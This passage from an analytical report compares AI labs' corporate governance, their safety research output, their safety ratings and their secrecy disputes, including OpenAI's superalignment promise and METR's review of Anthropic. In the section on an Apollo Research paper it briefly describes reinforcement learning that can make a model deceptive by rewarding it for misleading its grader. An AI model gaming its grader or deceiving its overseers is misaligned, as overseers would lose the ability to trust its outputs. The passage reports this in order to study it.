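| Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | Yes | The foundation supports medical research and humanitarian work |
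| Hershey, an American chocolate company | A trust with about 80% of the votes | Yes | The trust pays for a school |
| Bosch, a German engineering company | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes | No | A separate charitable foundation, with about 94% of the shares, funds public welfare work |

At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the controlling body needs profits to achieve its purpose, so its interests mostly match those of other shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also has a duty to provide a stable basis for the company's commercial and research work. Bosch avoids conflicts with outside investors by having none. The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, cited by Fried and Reiter, distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls to earn income from those it controls to make the business itself serve a social purpose. OpenAI belongs in the second group.

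Suppose a product would earn a profit of *π* and cause harm worth *d* to other people. A trust that exists to fund a school receives a share *s* of the profit, so it gains *sπ* and wants the product sold, as other shareholders do. A foundation that exists to benefit humanity must also count the harm. If it can do *g* dollars' worth of good with each dollar it receives, it should allow the product only if

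*sgπ* > *d*.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company. If a model would earn $10 billion and each dollar the Foundation gave away did $2 of good, its share would do $5.2 billion of good. It should therefore block the model if the expected harm exceeded $5.2 billion, while investors who ignored the harm would want to release it regardless. The harm from an extra chocolate bar is small, so Hershey's trustees rarely face such a choice. (OpenAI's charter is stricter than this formula for the company's own directors, who may not consider shareholders' profits at all in safety decisions.)

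Hansmann and the Danish economist Steen Thomsen have studied foundation ownership most closely. Denmark's foundation-owned companies earn solid profits and spend heavily on research. These results are little evidence of how foundation ownership would affect basic safety research, because a drug company can patent and sell much of what it discovers.

Danish founders may also have been more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company was already profitable, in which case good results wouldn't prove that the foundation improved it. These foundations usually want the company to earn more, so we can't infer from their record how often a foundation would block a very profitable but dangerous product.

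Hansmann and Thomsen's research, summarised in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, suggests that a controlling foundation is more effective when there is some distance between its directors and the company's managers, which helps to keep commercial aims from taking over. Foundation directors also do better if they think of themselves as "virtual owners" responsible for the company's future. Anthropic's trustees have the distance, but the chapter suggests that people on one-year terms are unlikely to develop this sense of ownership. The terms are renewable, though, so trustees who expect to be reappointed might develop it.

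### Which explanation fits OpenAI?

The superstakeholder explanation fits well with how OpenAI's board lost in November 2023, because the board's legal powers could not make the staff stay or restrain Microsoft. The chapter suggests that the nonprofit's directors were also too far from the company's daily work to foresee the reaction.

It is less helpful in explaining why the board acted so suddenly and gave the staff so little evidence. Fried and Reiter argue that this happened because the directors had no investors to answer to. They doubt that directors appointed by people with money at stake would have taken such a risk. That is probably true, but such directors might also have ignored serious problems with Altman's honesty as long as the company was growing.

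Fried and Reiter also argue that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and safety-minded researchers such as Sutskever and Murati later started rival companies. But the researchers might have left anyway, and some may do useful safety work elsewhere. If the dispute was mainly about Altman's candour, the directors were trying to restore proper oversight, and their failure did not necessarily make the models more dangerous. The investors nearly took a large loss but later made a great deal of money.

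The two explanations are compatible, since one mostly concerns why guardians start a confrontation and the other why they lose it. Neither emphasises how much the guardians demanded. Guardians at both OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's got results with limited demands: Unilever kept a factory open, and OpenAI's safety committee has delayed some releases. They failed when they tried to remove the chief executive or end a whole line of business. This comparison benefits from hindsight, and a serious danger may sometimes require a drastic decision. But a guardian who can demand a test or a short delay has an option between doing nothing and risking the whole company.

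Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's current guardians to be cautious for now, because the directors are different, competitors are stronger, and people remember the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. They worry more about the distant future. Nobody choosing the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 could have predicted what its members would fight about in 2021.

### Can better rules fix the problem?

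A repair that restrains reckless guardians may further weaken timid ones. The following table compares five possible repairs:

| Repair | Does it help guardians who do too little? | Does it restrain guardians who do too much? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kill switch for investors | No, it puts more pressure on them | Yes, if enough investors agree | Guardians are weakest when the mission is expensive |
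| Separate boards | Yes, by reducing commercial influence | No | Guardians know less about the company |
| Published rules | A little | A little | The company has less room to change or bend the rules quietly |
| An outside enforcer | Yes, if it is willing and well staffed | Sometimes | Politics can influence its decisions |
| Pay that doesn't depend on the share price | Yes, by giving staff less reason to resist | No | The company may lose staff to richer rivals |

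**A kill switch** can work even if investors never use it, because guardians who know that investors could remove them will avoid decisions that most investors would consider outrageous. Fried and Reiter think investors would probably leave the guardians alone if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public anger or government action. This seems too hopeful. People usually disagree about how serious a danger is until the harm has happened, so investors could sincerely believe that the guardians were overreacting.

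The effect of a switch also depends on who owns the shares. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so even a switch that required 90% of the shares would have let Unilever dismiss the guardians at any time. A high threshold gives more protection in a company with many independent investors. Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic went public, and it is unclear whether outside investors there still have such a switch. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement was untested, and that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

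**Separate boards** would help most at OpenAI, where nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also run the company. Guardians with no seat on the company's board can judge its decisions without having taken part in them. But they may hear about a problem only after managers have decided what to tell them. Separate guardians therefore need their own technical staff and the right to question employees directly, which cost money and may slow decisions. A kill switch held by investors is a poor substitute because it doesn't help guardians notice a danger.

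**Published rules** let employees, investors and the public check who can remove the guardians and what the guardians can block. Publication would be particularly useful at Anthropic, where some of the terms for changing the Trust are still not public. Companies lose little by publishing a trust agreement, since it shouldn't contain trade secrets. But publishing a vague agreement doesn't prevent disputes over its meaning. Ben & Jerry's published its merger terms in a shareholder document in 2000, and the company and its buyer still fought over what its social mission meant. A safety mission would be easier to enforce if the rules named specific powers, such as the power to delay a release for 60 days while outsiders test a model.

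**An outside enforcer** can act when guardians neglect their duty, whereas shareholders have little reason to. State attorneys general play this role for nonprofits, including OpenAI's, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they always have the will or political strength to act. Attorneys general may also put local interests first, as Pennsylvania's did over Hershey. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen its terms if those terms made it hard to sell shares.

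A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue on its behalf, so its creator appoints someone to enforce it, and a court can appoint one if the creator doesn't. Anthropic could have named a university or a group of safety researchers as enforcers, in addition to the company and its large shareholders. These outsiders would have more reason to sue trustees for being too lax. But the company would then face a greater risk of lawsuits, and it would have to choose enforcers who understood the technology but did not work for its rivals.

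Even a well-enforced trust covers only one company. Fried and Reiter warn that competitors without guardians will rush to take up the profitable projects a guarded company abandons. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that people who consider AI a serious threat should not rely on companies to govern themselves. A law that applied to every developer would reduce both problems, though legislators would have to agree on what it should require.

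**Pay that doesn't depend on the share price** deals with the superstakeholder problem most directly. In the earlier example, if the researcher received $2 million in cash whoever ran the company, they would have no financial reason to threaten to resign. Start-ups can rarely afford this. Large AI companies now have much more cash, but one that offered only salaries would still struggle to compete with rivals that offered shares. Its employees could also leave for other reasons, such as loyalty to a popular chief executive.

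A compromise is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents. Such awards typically depend on about three years' results, but some dangers may take much longer to appear. Companies may also set easy targets. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on environmental and social targets in executives' pay, which found that companies set targets executives nearly always met. An outside body such as Anthropic's Trust could set the safety targets instead, but staff might then put pressure on the trustees too.

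The company could also borrow to pay staff and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals, and cheap loans that would turn into shares if it abandoned its mission. Under either arrangement, shareholders would lose money if the company drifted from its mission. But lenders would have to accept lower returns for the sake of the mission, and there may be too few such lenders to finance a frontier lab. A small research group could borrow this way more easily because it would need far less money.

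## Do labs with safety missions produce and share more safety research?

A lab's legal form is only loosely linked to how much safety research it publishes. Anthropic, a PBC with a mission guardian, has published more safety papers since 2023 than any other frontier lab. But Google DeepMind, part of an ordinary listed corporation, is close behind and well ahead of OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls. Meta, another ordinary corporation, has published far fewer, and xAI has published none. Labs with safety missions also keep important findings secret, and Anthropic defends this partly on safety grounds.

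### Counting safety papers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the newest count in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The index lists research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems with the wrong goals. This includes interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but not work on making models more capable, papers on false answers, or the documents that accompany new models. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

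| Lab | Legal form | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | Company controlled by a nonprofit | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | Benefit corporation until May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

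Anthropic's lead comes entirely from 2025. Without that year, Google DeepMind has 31 papers, Anthropic 26 and OpenAI 19. The list's maintainer also changed in 2025, so part of Anthropic's jump may reflect different judgments about what to include. But Anthropic was much smaller than Google DeepMind for most of this period, so it probably published more per researcher.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that covers any research on making AI safer or more reliable. It compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, using an OpenAI model to sort them. It found 383 safety papers from the companies, about 18% of their papers on generative AI, and 795 from the universities, about 13% of theirs.

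For most comparisons, the study credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this method, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. The study is less useful for judging Meta, because it did not collect papers from Meta's website.

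The companies mostly wrote about training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since a company that publishes evidence of harm may lose customers or attract regulation. That is plausible, but the figure was only 6% for universities, which have no product to protect. The companies hold nearly all the data on how people use their models, which may explain much of the shortage of such papers in both groups.

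Nelson and Arrow's theory predicts that companies will do plenty of product research and little basic research. The published papers suggest roughly the opposite, probably because a company can profit from product research without publishing it. A count of papers doesn't measure how much product research the companies did.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Spending would be a better measure of effort than papers, but the big labs don't publish it. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. In the answers it published, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described their teams without giving a number. The institute published no figure for Google DeepMind. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+".

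In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years. Outsiders could in principle have checked whether it kept that promise.

The 20% that OpenAI announced was less than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the new total. The announcement also didn't make clear whether the team would get the full 20% every year or 5% a year for four years.

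Even so, OpenAI does not seem to have kept the promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

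The team did produce useful research. In December 2023 it published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, since people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed considerably better than its supervisor but below its full ability. The team had also started a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers.

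OpenAI moved some of the remaining members to other teams, and Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work. OpenAI kept publishing safety papers. The institute counted 12 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and OpenAI told it that several teams now work on alignment and interpretability. But OpenAI no longer has a separate team with a claim on a fixed share of resources.

Throughout this period, OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to put the mission first. It could have insisted on the 20%, but there is no public sign that it did. The board may have been in a poor position to try, because the promise covered the months before and after its failed dismissal of Sam Altman, which Sutskever had supported. A research budget written into the company's charter, with a published method of measuring it, would have been harder to abandon quietly.

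### Google DeepMind, the strongest counterexample

Google DeepMind is closer in legal form to Meta than to Anthropic, since it and Meta both belong to advertising companies with ordinary shareholders and founders who hold most of the votes. Yet it has published more than four times as many safety papers as Meta, which suggests that legal form is not decisive. Google DeepMind also supports outside work through a safety research fund that, according to the Future of Life Institute, gives away $5–15 million a year. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a similar fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute found no such programme at Meta or xAI.

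Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a legal form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

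The failed negotiations make the comparison more informative because DeepMind's founders, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, worried about advanced AI and wanted a structure that would protect their mission. They didn't get one, but their lab still published about as much safety research as Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that its leaders wanted the research done and had a rich parent company willing to pay for it.

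One reason to think corporate form may still matter is that Google DeepMind's yearly paper count fell from 13 in 2023 to nine in 2025, after the merger brought the lab closer to Google's products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its review of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. But the pace rose again in early 2026, to seven papers in five months, so the decline may not last.

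Labs also compete for the same researchers. A safety researcher who can't publish at Google DeepMind can apply to Anthropic, so Anthropic's existence may put pressure on Google to be more open. In that case, one lab's safety mission could increase the output of labs without one, and a simple comparison of the labs would miss this effect.

Google DeepMind's governance seems less able to stop a release than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The institute's report says it is unclear which internal body, if any, could halt one without the agreement of senior executives. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body outside management with some legal power to intervene.

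### What the outside ratings measure

The *AI Safety Index* also grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Lab | Overall score | Preparing for extreme risks | Sharing information | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B+ | B |
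| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | B- | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |

These scores favour the labs with missions, partly because one of the governance indicators is the company's legal structure, and Anthropic and OpenAI get some credit simply for having an unusual one. Anthropic's average published letter grade is 0.60 points higher than Google DeepMind's with the governance grade and 0.46 higher without it, so its lead doesn't depend on this indicator, though the indicator helps.

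The ratings also reward disclosure. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices, and that it has to accept official reports as accurate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered its questionnaire, but xAI did not.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at what companies had promised in writing. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, the median was 18%, and the business AI company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

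Anthropic was also the only company to describe in detail something like an executive in charge of risk, and most others scored zero on that criterion. This is some evidence that a lab with a safety mission writes better rules. But Stelling and colleagues checked only whether commitments existed, not how good they were or whether companies kept them. They also found that many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a commitment.

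Labs of every legal form have weakened some of their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all cut back earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The 2026 version makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" pause development in such a case, then that its response "may" include doing so, and then dropped the commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to continue with safeguards. The similarity suggests competition influenced these promises more than legal form did.

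### Secrecy in the name of safety

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build their successors, people may have less time to find and fix safety problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

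METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any private information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than removing evidence without saying so. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable.

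White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to provide the full report to a committee of the British Parliament that had asked for it. White's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), gave a safety reason and a commercial one. The safety reason is serious, because if the missing pages explain how to use AI to speed up AI research, publishing them could make the race more dangerous. Publishing them would also help Anthropic's competitors commercially. White accepted that withholding the full report made METR's work hard for others to verify.

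The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy within a week and argued that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold one. He also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. A confidential copy would not help rivals unless somebody leaked it, so a second refusal would need a better explanation, such as doubts about the committee's security.

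Anthropic's safety argument does less to justify another omission. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Including that caveat would have given the public a more accurate picture, and it is hard to see how it could have helped a competitor build anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

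Still, Anthropic let outsiders see this material and publish criticism of it. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. A company that shared nothing would have avoided both criticisms. Public criticism of Anthropic may therefore mean that it is more open than its rivals, not that it has more to hide.

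Other labs also control what outside testers can publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers may publish some findings about unreleased models after the company reviews them. Google DeepMind said it had published its own summaries for Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the final say over their content. OpenAI, which is overseen by a nonprofit, was more open than Google DeepMind on this point.

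Labs with safety missions don't clearly give better protection to staff who want to expose secrecy. For one of its measures, the institute scored labs on their written protections for employees who report deception or the suppression of safety results. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored ten out of ten, and OpenAI scored two. But these scores only describe policies, and the institute's reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

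### Research that rivals do share

Labs with different legal forms can publish together. On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presented a paper with four authors from Apollo and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo is a public benefit corporation with outside investors, while Redwood is a nonprofit.

The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This training can also make other traits more common, including unwanted ones. For example, a model that scores well by misleading its grader may become more deceptive in general. The researchers developed a mathematical way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common, and tested it on several models. Developers could use this to remove the cause of a bad trait instead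 of trying to suppress it afterwards.

This is nearly pure basic safety research. The loss *r* from helping rivals also seems small, because a general method for measuring bad traits reveals less than the details of how a company trains its best model. The evidence that METR collected at Anthropic was much more closely tied to the company's competitive advantage, and Anthropic kept most of it private. Whether a lab shares its research may depend more on how much it would help rivals than on who elects the lab's board.

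One paper is limited evidence. Apollo led the work and says on its website that the wider research agenda is its own and doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the other authors or their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic each allowed one researcher to contribute, which is a much smaller commitment than funding the whole project.

### Why the comparison proves little about cause

These comparisons cover only five labs, which differ in size, age, wealth and leadership as well as legal form. With so few cases, almost any of these differences could explain the pattern. For instance, Google DeepMind's output could reflect Google's money, and xAI's could reflect its late start.

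The founders also chose their companies' corporate forms. People who left OpenAI to found a safety-minded company would probably have published safety research even if they had set up an ordinary corporation. The form may therefore be a result of their concern for safety and have little effect of its own. It could still matter later, when the founders have left or the research has become more expensive, but the record since 2023 is too short to show that.

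Researchers also move between labs, as Leike, a leading safety researcher, did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. If a safety mission mainly attracts people who would have done similar work elsewhere, Anthropic produces more safety research, but the total across all labs increases little.

The counts depend on which sources researchers search and what they include. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of the newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, so anyone counting it has to decide which posts are substantial enough to include. The database that Strauss and colleagues started from contained no papers from Anthropic, the lab at the top of the other list, so they had to collect them from the company's website.

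Counting papers gives the same weight to a paper that changes how every lab trains its models as to one that nobody uses. Counting citations helps a little, but researchers may cite a famous lab's work because they have heard of it, or because only that lab had access to the model. Neither measure includes research that a company finished but did not share.

Following one lab as its corporate form changes would avoid some of these problems. xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, but it had no safety papers before or after the change, so its output could not have fallen. OpenAI is a better case. It completed its restructuring in October 2025 and published five safety papers in the first five months of 2026, a slightly faster rate than in 2025. Researchers had probably started most of those papers before the restructuring, so any effect on what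 OpenAI chooses to study would take longer to appear.
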